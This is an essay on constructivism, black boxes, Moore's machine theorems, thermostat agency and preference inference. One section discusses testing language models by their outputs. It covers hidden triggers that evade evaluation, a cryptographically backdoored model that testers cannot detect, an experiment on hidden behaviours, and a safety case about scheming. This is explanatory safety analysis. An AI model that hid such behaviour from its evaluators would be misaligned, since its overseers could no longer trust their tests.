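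Somebody on the path of *objectivity in parentheses* asks how a living system comes to know anything, and accepts that nobody can tell a perception from an illusion while having it. Maturana's example is a trout that leaps at an angler's feathered hook. The trout experiences catching a fly until it feels the hook, and only this later experience makes the earlier one an illusion. Maturana concluded that observers have no basis for claims about things that exist independently of what observers do. In his view, each way of making distinctions brings forth its own domain of reality. Physical existence, for example, comes from measuring mass, distance and time. He considered all these domains equally legitimate, though not equally desirable, and saw a disagreement as an invitation to reflect on how to live together.

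Maturana was writing in Chile under Pinochet, and von Glasersfeld, in *Distinguishing the Observer*, calls it fortunate that he survived his opposition to the dictator. Maturana's distrust of people who claimed that reality proved them right is understandable, but a dictator's opponents also need facts that hold whether or not the dictator accepts them. In 1991 a Chilean commission reported that agents of the state had killed more than 2,000 people or made them disappear. The report would have been much less useful to the victims' families if its findings had been valid only in the families' own domain of reality.

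Maturana didn't treat science as a matter of opinion. He gave four conditions that an explanation has to meet before modern scientists accept it. He stated them in general terms, but the frog can serve as an example:

1. Describe the phenomenon by saying what an observer must do to experience it. Here, that means turning a tadpole's eye, letting it grow up, covering its normal eye and showing it a worm.
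2. Propose a mechanism that would produce the experience, such as patches of retina that keep their old connections for life.
3. Deduce other experiences from the mechanism, and what an observer must do to have them. If a surgeon turns the eye by only 90 degrees, the frog should miss by 90 degrees, and it should still be missing years later.
4. Carry out those operations and have those experiences.

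The explanation stands only as long as the deduced experiences keep occurring, and only for the community that accepts the four conditions, whose members Maturana called standard observers. The conditions don't refer to an independent world. For a working scientist, he wrote, being objective just means not letting the hope for a particular result spoil the work. In 1978 he had described the method more conventionally, holding that a successful prediction entitled the scientist to say that the system under study has the same form as the model. By 1988 he held that a scientific explanation explains only the observer's experience.

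If frogs eventually correct their wiring, an observer who waits long enough won't have the experience that lifelong connections predict, so the explanation in Maturana's own example fails his four conditions. Maturana rejected the philosopher Karl Popper's proposal that science works by falsification, but applying his conditions here would falsify the explanation.

Maturana's account of disagreement is less convincing. He wrote that two scientists whose statements don't coincide belong to different communities. But two scientists may accept exactly the same conditions and still disagree about whether frogs ever recover, because one of them stopped watching too soon. They can settle the matter by watching the frogs for longer.

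### Keys and locks

Von Glasersfeld's standard for knowledge, viability, plays a similar role to structural coupling. Becerra (2016), in *De la autopoiesis a la objetividad*, explains that von Glasersfeld modelled viability on evolution. Reality limits which ideas survive, as the environment limits which animals do, but reality doesn't cause the ideas.

Von Glasersfeld illustrated the difference between fitting and matching with a key, which fits a lock if it opens it. Keys of quite different shapes can open the same lock, so a key that works needn't be a copy of the owner's key, let alone a picture of the lock. Matching is a stricter relation, like that between two paints of the same colour. Von Glasersfeld thought that traditional philosophers wanted knowledge to match reality, whereas to be viable, knowledge only has to fit it.

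A key can reveal more about a lock than this suggests. Suppose a lock has five pins, each of which can be any of six lengths, so that there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible locks. If a key opens this lock and none of the others, a locksmith can read the lengths of all five pins from its cuts. If a burglar's tool opens all 7,776, the locksmith can't learn from it which of them this lock is. So a fit is more informative when the key would have failed to open more of the other possible locks. A normal frog can hit flies all over its field of view, and very few ways of wiring an eye to a tongue would allow that.

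Von Glasersfeld could reply that the locksmith knows about pins only from experience with other locks. That is true, but the 7,775 keys that won't turn pose the same problem for von Glasersfeld as the ball that bounces unexpectedly in Wallin's example.

Some constructivists think Maturana strayed too far from von Glasersfeld. Becerra reports that one of them, Kenny, called Maturana a "radical realist" for saying that living things act on an implicit trust in their surroundings. In Maturana's example, a butterfly doesn't doubt that there is air when it takes off. Becerra answers that behaviour only has to be viable to survive evolution, and that such trust is often disappointed. The frog with the rotated eye would be a good example.

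### Can Maturana's position survive its own claims?

Since Plato, philosophers have objected that relativism refutes itself. Maturana is open to this objection because he wrote that every statement is valid in some domain of reality and that none is intrinsically false. By that principle, the realist's statement that some things are false in every domain must also be valid in some domain. If Maturana's principle holds only in his own domain, a realist can ignore it. If it holds in every domain, it is the kind of claim he said nobody could make.

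Maturana was willing to let the realist ignore his view. He wrote that people choose between the two paths by preference, not by rational argument. Reason can't force people to accept premises they don't already hold, so he could only "seduce" them. This avoids the contradiction, but it also means he can't tell a realist that realism is a mistake.

Maturana didn't always keep to this. He said that our emotions decide which path we take, and that human biology makes this true even of people who don't realise it. He said he was speaking from the perspective of "objectivity in parentheses", but something that is true whether or not anybody is aware of it sounds very like an independent fact.

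The same difficulty affects Maturana's use of biology. His examples can't prove that nobody can say how things are apart from the observer, because each one relies on a claim of that kind. The trout example works only if the thing on the water really is a hook with feathers, and the frog example works only if a surgeon really turned the eye.

A constructivist might answer that Maturana assumed the realist's biology to show where it leads. That is a fair way to argue, but if the argument succeeds, it discredits that biology, and he needed biology for the rest of his theory. Maturana accepted that his reasoning was circular. He used observing both as his tool and as the thing to be explained, and in 1978 he said he had to take the "subject dependent nature of science" as his starting point. This is consistent, but it makes the frog an illustration of his view rather than evidence for it. A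 realist can also argue in a circle, by using eyes and microscopes to explain why eyes are usually reliable.

Even if all domains are equally legitimate, some descriptions within science are better than others, because the four conditions eliminate many of them. Someone who says that the operated frog hit the worm has to explain why the worm is still there. If he redefines "hit" to mean "struck in the opposite direction from", he is making the same claim as everyone else in different words.

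Maturana offered only preference as a basis for choosing between science and other domains. Suppose a healer says spirits have turned the frog against worms, and doesn't accept the four conditions. Maturana could call this explanation undesirable, but not false. He thought this restraint made people less likely to bully each other, and perhaps it does. But a realist can also be polite to the healer while pointing out that turning the eye back should restore the frog's aim, whatever anybody believes about spirits.

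### If the frog starves

Maturana and Varela's frog has one good eye and would probably get enough to eat. If a surgeon rotated both eyes of an adult frog and returned it to its pond, it would strike away from almost all its prey and starve to death unless its wiring corrected itself in time.

An observer describing this has to choose what to track, such as the frog's weight rather than the pond's temperature. Saying "it starved" is also a claim about causes, which the observer can test with two more frogs. One has the same operation, but somebody puts food into its mouth every day. For the other, the surgeon loosens both eyes and puts them back the right way up. If both live, the original frog probably died because it couldn't catch food, and observers can conclude this without agreeing that its death was bad.

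Maturana could accept all of this. In his terms, a living system that loses its coupling with its medium disintegrates. He could add, correctly, that "frog" and "death" are distinctions an observer makes, but making different distinctions wouldn't keep the frog alive.

Calling the strikes failures also requires a view about what they should achieve. They failed to feed the frog, but they count as a success if the question is whether the nerve fibres grew back to their old targets, which Sperry became famous for showing. A frog that struck this way would starve in a pond, but the strikes are harmless if somebody feeds it by hand in the laboratory.

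A biologist might say that evolution supplies the standard, since frogs have this strike only because their ancestors succeeded in hitting prey. Maturana resisted this view because he thought that observers read a function into the result of selection afterwards, and that this misleads them about what happens during selection. Even if the biologist is right about what the tongue is for, frogs' evolutionary history can't establish that it matters whether this frog eats. Two people who disagree about whether the tongue missed can look for the worm. If they disagree about whether the frog failed, they can each say what they wanted it to do, and they may find that they disagree because one cares about the frog and the other about the worm.

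## A box with hidden states: what questioning from outside can settle

Sperry operated on frogs to find out how their eyes connect to their brains. In the 1960s, Ashby gave graduate students at the Biological Computer Laboratory a small aluminium box with two switches and two lamps. Flipping a switch changed the lamps, but the same flip had different effects at different times. Ashby told the students to find out how the box worked without opening it, and said he would be back in the morning.

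Von Foerster (2003), in *Understanding Understanding*, recalls looking in on them late at night and telling them to give up. They replied that they had almost got it. At six in the morning they were still sitting there, "pale and green". They relaxed when Ashby told them that there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities. Ashby had made the box, but he may not have been able to work it out either. In *Anecdotes* (2013), a blog post, Stuart Umpleby recalls that Ashby spent many hours at his kitchen table trying to understand what was going on inside it.

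Cyberneticians call such a thing a *black box*, meaning a system known only through what people put into it and what comes out. There can be good reasons not to open one. In a chapter of *Frictions* (2023), Thomas Fischer and Andrei Cretu repeat McCulloch's story of a wartime meeting at Princeton about two imaginary boxes captured from the Germans. The first had exploded when somebody opened it, so the scientists had to decide what to do with the second.

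### Counting machines

Ashby's box still carries its old laboratory label, "Ashby's Elementary NTM". NTM stands for *non-trivial machine*, von Foerster's term for a machine whose response depends on a hidden state that changes with use. A *trivial machine* always gives the same output for the same input.

Von Foerster's example of a trivial machine is a code that turns A into B, B into C, C into D and D into A. Four letters allow 24 such codes, because the first letter can become any of four, the second any of the remaining three, and so on. Three trials will show which code a machine uses, since only one letter is then left for the last input, though von Foerster says four. If different inputs may give the same output, each of the four inputs has four possible outputs, and there are 4⁴ = 256 trivial machines.

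A non-trivial machine needs two rules:

y = f(x, z) and z′ = g(x, z),

where x is the input, z the present state, y the output and z′ the next state. Someone who enters A twice may get B the first time and D the second, because the first A changed the state. Von Foerster counted these machines by giving each state its own table of outputs. With 24 states and four inputs, the tables have 96 entries, and each entry can be any of four letters. That makes

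4^(4×24) = 4⁹⁶ ≈ 6.3 × 10⁵⁷

machines. He allowed up to 256 states, one for each trivial machine, which gives 4^(4×256) = 2²⁰⁴⁸, or about 3 × 10⁶¹⁶. His printed figure is 10⁶²⁰, roughly three thousand times too large, though nothing in his argument depends on it.

His formula leaves out g, the rule for the next state. If each of the 96 entries must also specify one of 24 next states, there are 96⁹⁶ possible tables, about 2 × 10¹⁹⁰. Many of them describe the same machine with its states renamed, but the total is still far larger than his.

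The figure that Ashby gave the students is harder to explain. Von Foerster describes the box as having four inputs, four outputs and four inner states, then a few lines later mentions 24 states. A machine with four of each has 16 table entries, and each entry combines one of four outputs with one of four next states, so there are at most 16¹⁶ such machines. That is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, far below 10¹²⁶. Fischer and Cretu worked backwards and found that von Foerster's formula needs about 52 states, since 256⁵² is 1.7 × 10¹²⁵. Because telephone exchanges once used a rotary switch with 52 positions, Fischer and Cretu built an imitation of the box around one. They don't know whether the original contains such a switch, because they respected its owners' wish to keep it shut.

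### Ninety-six questions

Analysing a machine with 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ alternatives doesn't require checking them one at a time. Von Foerster argued that such a machine was beyond analysis, and he was right that a computer checking one alternative every microsecond would need more time than has passed since the world began. But each entry in the machine's output table eliminates three-quarters of the remaining candidates, just as each answer on a form with 96 four-option questions eliminates three-quarters of the remaining ways to fill it in, of which there are 4⁹⁶ at the start. Someone who could put the machine into any state, enter a letter, and see both the output and the next state would know the whole machine, including g, after 96 questions.

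Ashby's students could neither set the state nor see it. Suppose a machine with 24 states works like a combination lock. It shows 0 until someone enters a secret sequence of 23 letters, each A, B, C or D. A correct letter moves it one state forward, and a wrong one sends it back to the start. Someone who could set and see the state could find the sequence with 96 questions. An outside observer sees the same zeros for every wrong sequence and has 4²³, or about 70 trillion, sequences to try. Even with a reset button and a million attempts a second, the search could take more than two years.

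So von Foerster was right that patient questioning can fail to identify even a small machine. The number of candidates doesn't explain why, because a person who can see the states starts with exactly the same candidates as a person who can't.

Fischer and Cretu's imitation of the box is much easier to work out than the lock, because every flip of a switch moves it on by one position. They calculate that an experimenter would need almost 422 bits of information to predict it, and write that without this knowledge it "appears forever enigmatic". But 416 of those bits are the table that records whether each of the two lamps is lit at each of 52 positions and four switch settings. Each look at the lamps gives two bits, so 208 well-chosen looks would complete the table. The other 5.7 bits give the current position, which the experimenter doesn't need because they can start counting from any position.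 A student who knew the design, and could flip both switches together when necessary, could finish in about 17 minutes at one flip every five seconds.

The original students didn't know the design, so if they had noticed a pattern repeating every 52 flips, they couldn't have been sure that it would continue.

Von Foerster told his audience that he would not prove the problem unsolvable in principle, only that solving it would take too much time and money. His printed text then lists non-trivial machines, like trivial ones, as "analytically determinable", although his argument requires the opposite. The wording is presumably a slip, but it is correct for a large class of non-trivial machines.

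### What Moore proved

The American mathematician Edward F. Moore published the relevant theorems in 1956, the same year as Ashby's textbook. He considered machines with a finite number of states, in which the output depends on the present state, and the next state depends on the present state and the input. The experimenter may enter whatever he likes and record the outputs, but he may not open the machine. Moore's own example has four states:

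| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 0 | q4 | q3 |
| q2 | 0 | q1 | q3 |
| q3 | 0 | q4 | q4 |
| q4 | 1 | q2 | q2 |

Suppose the experimenter has this table, sees the output 0, and wants to know which state the machine is in. It could be q1, q2 or q3. If he enters 1, both q1 and q2 lead to q3, and he can no longer find out which of the two the machine started in. If he enters 0, he can no longer distinguish q1 from q3 for the same reason. Some experiment can distinguish any two of these states, but no experiment on a single machine is certain to identify the starting state. The observer destroys evidence by observing, as Wiener's anthropologist disturbs the village. If the experimenter has a second machine in the same state, he can enter 0 into one and 1 into the other, and the two outputs together identify the starting state.

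Moore's second theorem is more troublesome because extra copies of the machine don't help. For any machine and any finite experiment on any number of copies of it, there are other machines that would give the same results in that experiment but different results in some further one. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2018) quotes the theorem in full.

Moore also proved that a long enough experiment on one machine will identify it, apart from the names of its states, if the experimenter knows how many states it has, that it can get from any state to any other, and that no two of its states behave identically. The experiment may have to be very long, as with the combination lock. But if two states of a machine with n states behave differently at all, some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs will reveal the difference, so knowing the number of states puts a limit on the length of sequence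 needed.

What an experimenter can conclude therefore depends on where the number of states comes from. As Fields explains, an experimenter who has worked out a complete set of rules from his records may have found the whole machine, or only the part of a larger machine that his experiments happened to reach. They can establish a minimum number of states, but never a maximum.

### A thousand zeros

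A box has one button and a display. Someone presses the button a thousand times, and the display shows 0 each time. On the next press it shows 1.

After the thousandth press, the simplest explanation was a box with one state that always shows 0. A box with 1,001 states could have produced the same record by moving to the next state at each press and showing 1 only in the last. Ten relays with two positions each would be enough to build it, since they have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states between them.

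Suppose the observer had known beforehand that the box had at most 1,000 states and followed fixed rules. With only one button, each state has only one successor, so once the box returns to an earlier state it repeats itself forever. A thousand presses would then have taken it through every state it could ever reach. If every press showed 0, the observer would have proved, without opening the box, that it would always show 0.

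Suppose the box outputs 0 for 1,000 presses and 1 on the next. If it follows fixed rules, it has at least 1,001 states, but a loose wire could also have produced the 1. If there is a reset button, the observer can repeat the test. The box may contain a counter if the 1 always appears on press 1,001, whereas irregular timing suggests a loose wire. Even then, the observer can't rule out an unexpected output on press 5,000.

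Before the 1 appeared, two observers could have looked at the same thousand zeros and disagreed. If one had said that the box always shows 0 and the other that it would show 1 on the next press, they could have settled it by pressing the button. If the second had said only that it would show 1 some day, no number of zeros could have proved him wrong unless they had agreed on a maximum number of states. They would have needed a reason for that maximum from outside the box's output, such as the builder's word or a count of the relays.

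It is still possible to learn a machine's rules from its behaviour. In *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces*, Giantamidis and Tripakis (2016) describe an algorithm that reconstructs a Moore machine from recorded inputs and outputs. They prove that it finds the right machine if the records include a "characteristic sample", which exists for every Moore machine. Roughly, this sample contains inputs that reach every state, every possible single step from each state, and enough further inputs to tell the states apart. For the box with the counter, it must include a run of at least a thousand presses, but an observer who has never seen the 1 can't know that. As the records grow, the algorithm will eventually settle on the right machine, but the observer can't tell from the records when it has done so.

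### Whitening the box

In Glanville's account, an observer who questions a black box "whitens" it by building up a "functional description" of how its outputs follow from its inputs. Nizami (2020), in *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, traces this idea through Glanville's essays from 1982 to 2009 and finds that it changed. In the early version, observer and box gradually whiten each other, since the output of each is the input of the other. Together they form a white box, which is black again to anyone observing the pair from outside. In the later version, neither ever becomes completely white. Nizami suggests the idea changed because Glanville first had trivial machines in mind and later non-trivial ones.

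Mutual whitening makes sense for a psychiatrist and a patient, who form opinions of each other. The idea is harder to apply to an aluminium box, although a counter inside one does keep a sort of record of the person pressing the button.

Glanville also wrote that nobody can see inside a black box because "there is nothing to see: there is nothing there". He regarded the box as a principle that observers use to explain behaviour, not an object. But Nizami points out that Glanville also said the box has a mechanism. Ashby made the point more carefully. He described a mechanical device and an electrical one that behave alike, and noted that if someone covers the middle of each, no number of tests will tell them apart.

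This is a different limit from Moore's. Ashby's two devices differ in what they are made of but would still agree after infinitely many tests, so a person who only wants to predict the output can ignore the difference. Moore's theorem concerns machines that have agreed so far and will disagree later, which matters for prediction because a description that has worked a thousand times can fail on the next test. Glanville's talk of whitening tends to conflate the two limits.

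Nizami adds that a non-trivial machine can consist entirely of trivial parts. In Moore's machine, one fixed table gives the next state and another gives the output. Each table is perfectly predictable to anyone who can see its inputs. The difficulty arises because an outside observer can't see the state passing from one table to the other.

### The Enigma

In a later account of the students' night, von Foerster said of Ashby's box that "you can't crack the code of that machine". But Fischer (2013), in *Enigmatic mechanisms in defense of the capability to have new ideas*, shows that the non-trivial machine has the same structure as the Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, whose code the Allies broke. The operator's keys are the inputs, the lamps that show the coded letters are the outputs, and the rotor positions are the hidden state. Each key press moves at least one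 rotor, so typing A twice will usually light two different lamps.

Polish mathematicians first broke the Enigma in the early 1930s. British codebreakers read enormous numbers of its messages during the war, even though the standard army model had about 1.6 × 10²⁰ possible settings, more than the maximum for a machine with four inputs, four outputs and four states.

Fischer calls his research informal and speculative, which applies particularly to his suggestion that the Enigma inspired Ashby's machines through Alan Turing. He and Cretu note in their later chapter that the Enigma's rotors move on regardless of which letter comes out, whereas the output of the black box Ashby built in 1954 fed back into its memory. But the general definition of a non-trivial machine covers both designs, so the breaking of the Enigma is enough by itself to refute the claim that a hidden, changing state makes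 a machine impossible to analyse.

Codebreakers working on the Enigma had less freedom than Ashby's students, because they couldn't press the keys on a German operator's machine and watch the lamps, but they knew far more about the design. French intelligence had bought documents from a German informant, and codebreakers knew that the Enigma never turned a letter into itself. They could also guess phrases in routine messages such as weather reports. They had the sort of information that, by Moore's second theorem, nobody can obtain from inputs and outputs alone, and they used it to learn more from the inputs and outputs. Their success therefore doesn't show that they could have analysed every machine of this kind.

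Fischer was more interested in another weakness, which is that the non-trivial machine doesn't account for human spontaneity. Von Foerster wanted it to stand for people, who are unpredictable, and complained that schools try to turn children into trivial machines. A child who answers "green" when asked for two times three soon learns to say "six". But given the same starting state and the same inputs, even a non-trivial machine will do the same thing every time, however much it surprises an observer who can't see the state. Its unpredictability therefore depends on what the observer knows. For example, a German officer who had the day's Enigma settings could predict the machine's output perfectly, while someone who found a coded message in the street would be baffled by it.

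### Fields's finite observer

In *Building the Observer into the System*, Fields (2016) uses the black box as a model of all observation. His observer sends the box a string of bits, waits, records the string that comes back and tries again. Recording a bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, so an observer with limited energy can only make a finite record. Fields defines a black box as a system about which nobody can have any information beyond such a record, except hypotheses.

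By this definition, opening the box doesn't solve the problem. Opening a laptop reveals sealed components, and opening those reveals more parts whose behaviour needs explaining. Fields concludes, following a remark of Ashby's, that real objects are black boxes at every level. He also lets the line between observer and system fall anywhere. A Geiger counter can be part of either, and moving the line doesn't change what happens.

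His 2018 paper has a good example of what a limited observer misses. A Geiger counter typically shows 3 counts a second when it is one metre from a cobalt source, and also when it is two metres from a caesium source four times as strong. An observer who has only the counter, and no measure of distance, can't tell which source is there. Fields says that extra information, such as how far the observer has moved, might separate the two cases. Knowing the distance moved would do so, at least roughly, because radiation from a small source falls off with the square of the distance. If the observer moves half a metre closer, the count should rise to about 12 for the cobalt but only to about 5 for the caesium.

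Looking inside a box is more like taking that half-metre step than Fields's account suggests. A student who opens Ashby's box and counts ten relays could be mistaken, since a relay might have hidden parts of its own. But engineers know a good deal about relays from other machines, and on that evidence ten of them give the box 1,024 states, which is the information Moore's positive result requires. Fields insists that scientists can still build models and test them, and that the theorem only rules out treating the list of variables found so far as certainly complete. Hopkins's rats, for example, fell ill on diets that seemed to contain everything they needed.

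### Testing a language model by its outputs

A language model is easier to question than Ashby's box in two ways. Testers can run as many copies as they like from the same starting point, so they can avoid Moore's problem of an input that destroys evidence. They also write the prompt, which does most of the work of a hidden state. While a model's internal settings stay fixed, the chances of each response depend on the text in front of it, including the earlier part of the conversation. In von Foerster's terms, a model on its own is close to a trivial machine with dice inside. (A product with a memory or access to the web is another matter, because files and websites can change between one test and the next.)

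The difficulty is the size of the table. If a model recognises 100,000 different words and word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 pieces each, far too many to cover with ninety-six questions. The model is a finite program of known size, which limits how complicated its behaviour can be. But a thousand zeros were conclusive only for a box with at most a thousand states, and the limit for a model is too large to help.

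*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a conclusion much like Moore's. No finite set of behavioural tests, however well designed, can separate two hypotheses about a model that predict the same results on those tests but different behaviour elsewhere. The paper suggests treating the tests as instruments that "bound behavior within a specified regime". Such bounds are still useful. Two laboratories that draw prompts at random from the same collection should get similar rates of, say, dangerous medical advice, and if they don't, they can look for the mistake. They can't use these results to predict how the model will respond to prompts unlike any in the collection.

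How much this matters depends on how often testers come across whatever sets off the unwanted behaviour. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models with a trigger that is rare in testing and common in use. If a share ε of the test prompts contains the trigger and testers try m prompts, they can expect to meet it mε times, and the chance that they never meet it is

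(1 − ε)ᵐ ≈ e^(−mε).

If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, ten thousand tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Running three hundred thousand tests reduces that chance to about 5 per cent. More testing therefore solves the problem, provided the trigger appears in the kind of prompts being tested. For the worst case, the paper uses cryptography to construct a model something like the combination lock, whose bad behaviour depends on a secret. Under standard assumptions about which calculations are hard, no tester without the secret can distinguish this model from a safe one in a practical amount of time.

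These proofs show that such models are possible, but they don't show that any company has released one. The experiment in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) is a little closer to practice. The researchers compared toy models that had a hidden behaviour with controls that didn't. They tried ten known techniques for drawing out such behaviour, collected 100 responses from each model for each technique, and had another AI model judge them. The judge found signs of the hidden behaviour about equally often in both groups, so the tests couldn't show which models had it. But the researchers had made these models for the experiment, and techniques they didn't try might have worked.

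A safety standard can also require more than testing can show. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to pursue aims of its own in secret. One objection it sets out is that systems able to cause severe harm must typically be shown to have a failure probability of around one in a billion, which no known method can show by black-box testing alone. To be 95 per cent confident of such a rate, testers would need about three billion independent trials without a failure, all under the conditions in which people will use the system. The trials can't settle whether a language model should have to meet so strict a standard, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable.

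*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proposes two remedies, making finer distinctions or adding a source of information that the model doesn't control. A grader who records only whether a model refused a request will give the same mark to a model that refused because the request was dangerous and one that refused because it misread the request. The grader may be able to tell them apart by reading the transcripts. The other remedy might mean examining the model's internals or the developer's records of its training. Ashby's students could similarly have opened their box. If Fischer and Cretu guessed correctly, the students would have found a rotary switch and could have counted its positions, whereas someone who opens a language model finds billions of numbers and has to work out what they do.

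## A thermostat: whether having a goal depends on the describer

Ashby's students could have settled most of their questions by opening the box, but people who agree on how a thermostat works still disagree about whether it has a goal. In a simple thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools, which closes a switch and turns the heater on. As the room warms, the strip bends back and turns the heater off.

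Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow held in 1943 that a target-seeking torpedo was purposeful in itself. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) note in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that some writers count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others say such devices only behave as if they were agents. They add that people now disagree about language models in much the same way.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the question has no answer until an observer has made certain choices. The sixteen authors, all but one of them at Google DeepMind, work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and take four conditions for it largely from a 2009 paper by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and two colleagues:

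1. The system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
2. It is the source of its own actions.
3. It has a goal.
4. It adapts what it does to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.

A *reference frame* is the set of choices an observer must make to apply all four. Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical, and say they have neither a rigorous definition of a frame nor a formal proof.

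### Four choices about one thermostat

An observer can draw the boundary around the box on the wall, around the box and the heater, or around the box, the heater and the person who turns the dial. If the boundary includes the person, the system turns itself down when everyone goes on holiday. Abel and colleagues borrow a similar example from Niels Bohr, in which a stick may or may not count as part of the person using it. They concede that the choice of boundary may differ in kind from the other conditions, because moving the boundary changes which system people are talking about. Two people therefore don't contradict each other if one says that the box can't plan for a holiday and the other says that the system that includes the person can.

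Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) go further in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*. They define agents as systems that model their surroundings, and hold that only something with parts can do this. They conclude that an atom could be an agent if we regard it as made of particles, but not if we treat it as a single thing. This seems to make agency depend too much on the description, since an atom still has electrons when a physicist treats it as a point.

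The second condition is meant to separate a bird, which flaps its own wings, from a wall that falls because a wrecking ball hits it. Here Abel and colleagues rely on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A rock that perfectly blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adjust if someone widened the pipe.

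Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, on ice. It goes the way it chooses three times in four and slips the other way once in four, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

against 0.30 if it heads left. If the experimenters now put the cheese on the left nine times in ten, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change should head left. If they leave the cheese on the right but make the mouse slip three times in four, it should also head left, in order to end up on the right.

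An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch the cooler on whenever the room is cold, making it colder. But designers who knew about the cooler would have wired the switch the other way, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say the same of most reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts but the program it produces generally doesn't.

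The choice of variables (the list from which Ashby's observer started) also affects which variable the modeller identifies as the decision. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer, its blueprint and the correctness of its readings. A modeller who includes all three finds that the designer chooses the blueprint to get correct readings. One who leaves out the blueprint finds that the designer chooses the thermometer, and one who leaves out the readings finds that the designer chooses the blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer. These results are compatible because all three models describe the same design process, and the last two each omit one variable.

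Abel and colleagues illustrate the condition about goals with a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. An observer can describe it as having the goal of 20°, but could also describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues argue that observers need some further principle to tell meaningful goals from meaningless ones.

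It matters how the thermostat is broken, though. Suppose the room loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. When it is 10° outside, the room needs 1,000 watts to stay at 20°. If the temperature outside drops to 0° and only the dial is jammed, the thermostat will run the heater for twice as long and the room will stay at 20°. If the heater itself is stuck at 1,000 watts, the room will cool to 10°. Observers can therefore tell the two faults apart by the room's temperature only after the weather changes. They may still argue about whether the jammed thermostat has a goal, but they can agree that it corrects for the weather and that the stuck heater doesn't.

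Some physicists have looked for a physical sign of goals. In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) reasons that because goal-directed systems reach the same end state from many starting states, goal-directed behaviour occurs exactly where the entropy of an open subsystem falls. But by this criterion a cup of coffee would count as goal-directed, since it cools to room temperature whether it starts at 60° or 90°, and loses entropy as it does. Samengo adds that goal-directed agents can typically get round obstacles. This would exclude the coffee, but observers would have to agree on what counts as getting round an obstacle.

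If adapting means changing output in response to input, a thermostat adapts, because it turns the heater on when the room gets cold. If adapting requires a change of rule, it doesn't, because its rule is always "on below 20°, off above". A thermostat that learns when its owners get up does change its rule, but it follows a fixed procedure for learning, so an observer with a stricter definition can still say it doesn't adapt. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

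### Always choosing A

The difficulty with goals also has a mathematical form. Suppose somebody always picks A over B. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, who try to work out rewards from behaviour, usually assume that people choose rationally, give or take some random error. They would infer that A is worth more to this person, say 1 against 0. Without the assumption, other combinations fit equally well:

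| Reward for A | Reward for B | How the person chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | takes the larger reward | A |
| 0 | 1 | takes the smaller reward | A |
| 0 | 0 | any way at all, if ties go to A | A |

Some of the ambiguity in rewards is harmless. Rewards of 11 and 10 rank A above B just as 1 and 0 do, much as the warmer of two rooms has the higher temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. But the difference between the first two rows of the table matters, because a waiter who wants to please this person should do opposite things depending on which row is correct.

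Watching more choices doesn't settle what a person values. Someone who picks A over B and B over C may value them at 2, 1 and 0 and choose well, or at 0, 1 and 2 and choose as badly as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even if the observer knows what a person would do in every situation, any rewards fit, given a suitable account of how the person chooses. Nor does the waiter have a policy that rules out a loss. If rewards can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, always bringing A could mean a loss of 2 for the customer each time. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other policy guarantees a smaller one.

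Scientists often deal with an excess of hypotheses by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the rewards and the way of choosing. They argue that it doesn't pick out the right pair:

1. A program for any pair that fits the behaviour can also produce the behaviour, by applying the way of choosing to the rewards. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
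2. A few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into a degenerate pair, such as "the person gets 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and takes the larger reward". Degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. Reversing both the rewards and the way of choosing takes very little code, so a sensible account of what someone wants is about as simple as its exact opposite.
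4. A sensible account must also say which of the person's choices are mistakes and how bad they are, so it is probably longer than the degenerate ones.

They prove the results about degenerate and reversed pairs for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The results need this restriction because somebody could always invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character. They conjecture that a sensible account is longer, and support this with evidence of how messy human error is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of people's preferences would need to include the size of each effect.

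Daniel Kokotajlo objected to this part of the argument in a 2019 reply on the forum LessWrong, saying that similar reasoning would stop physicists from using simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions. The objection has some force against the conjecture, because the shortest program for a person's behaviour might well contain something like their wishes. But even if the sensible account is short, its opposite is nearly as short, so the waiter still can't use simplicity to tell what to bring.

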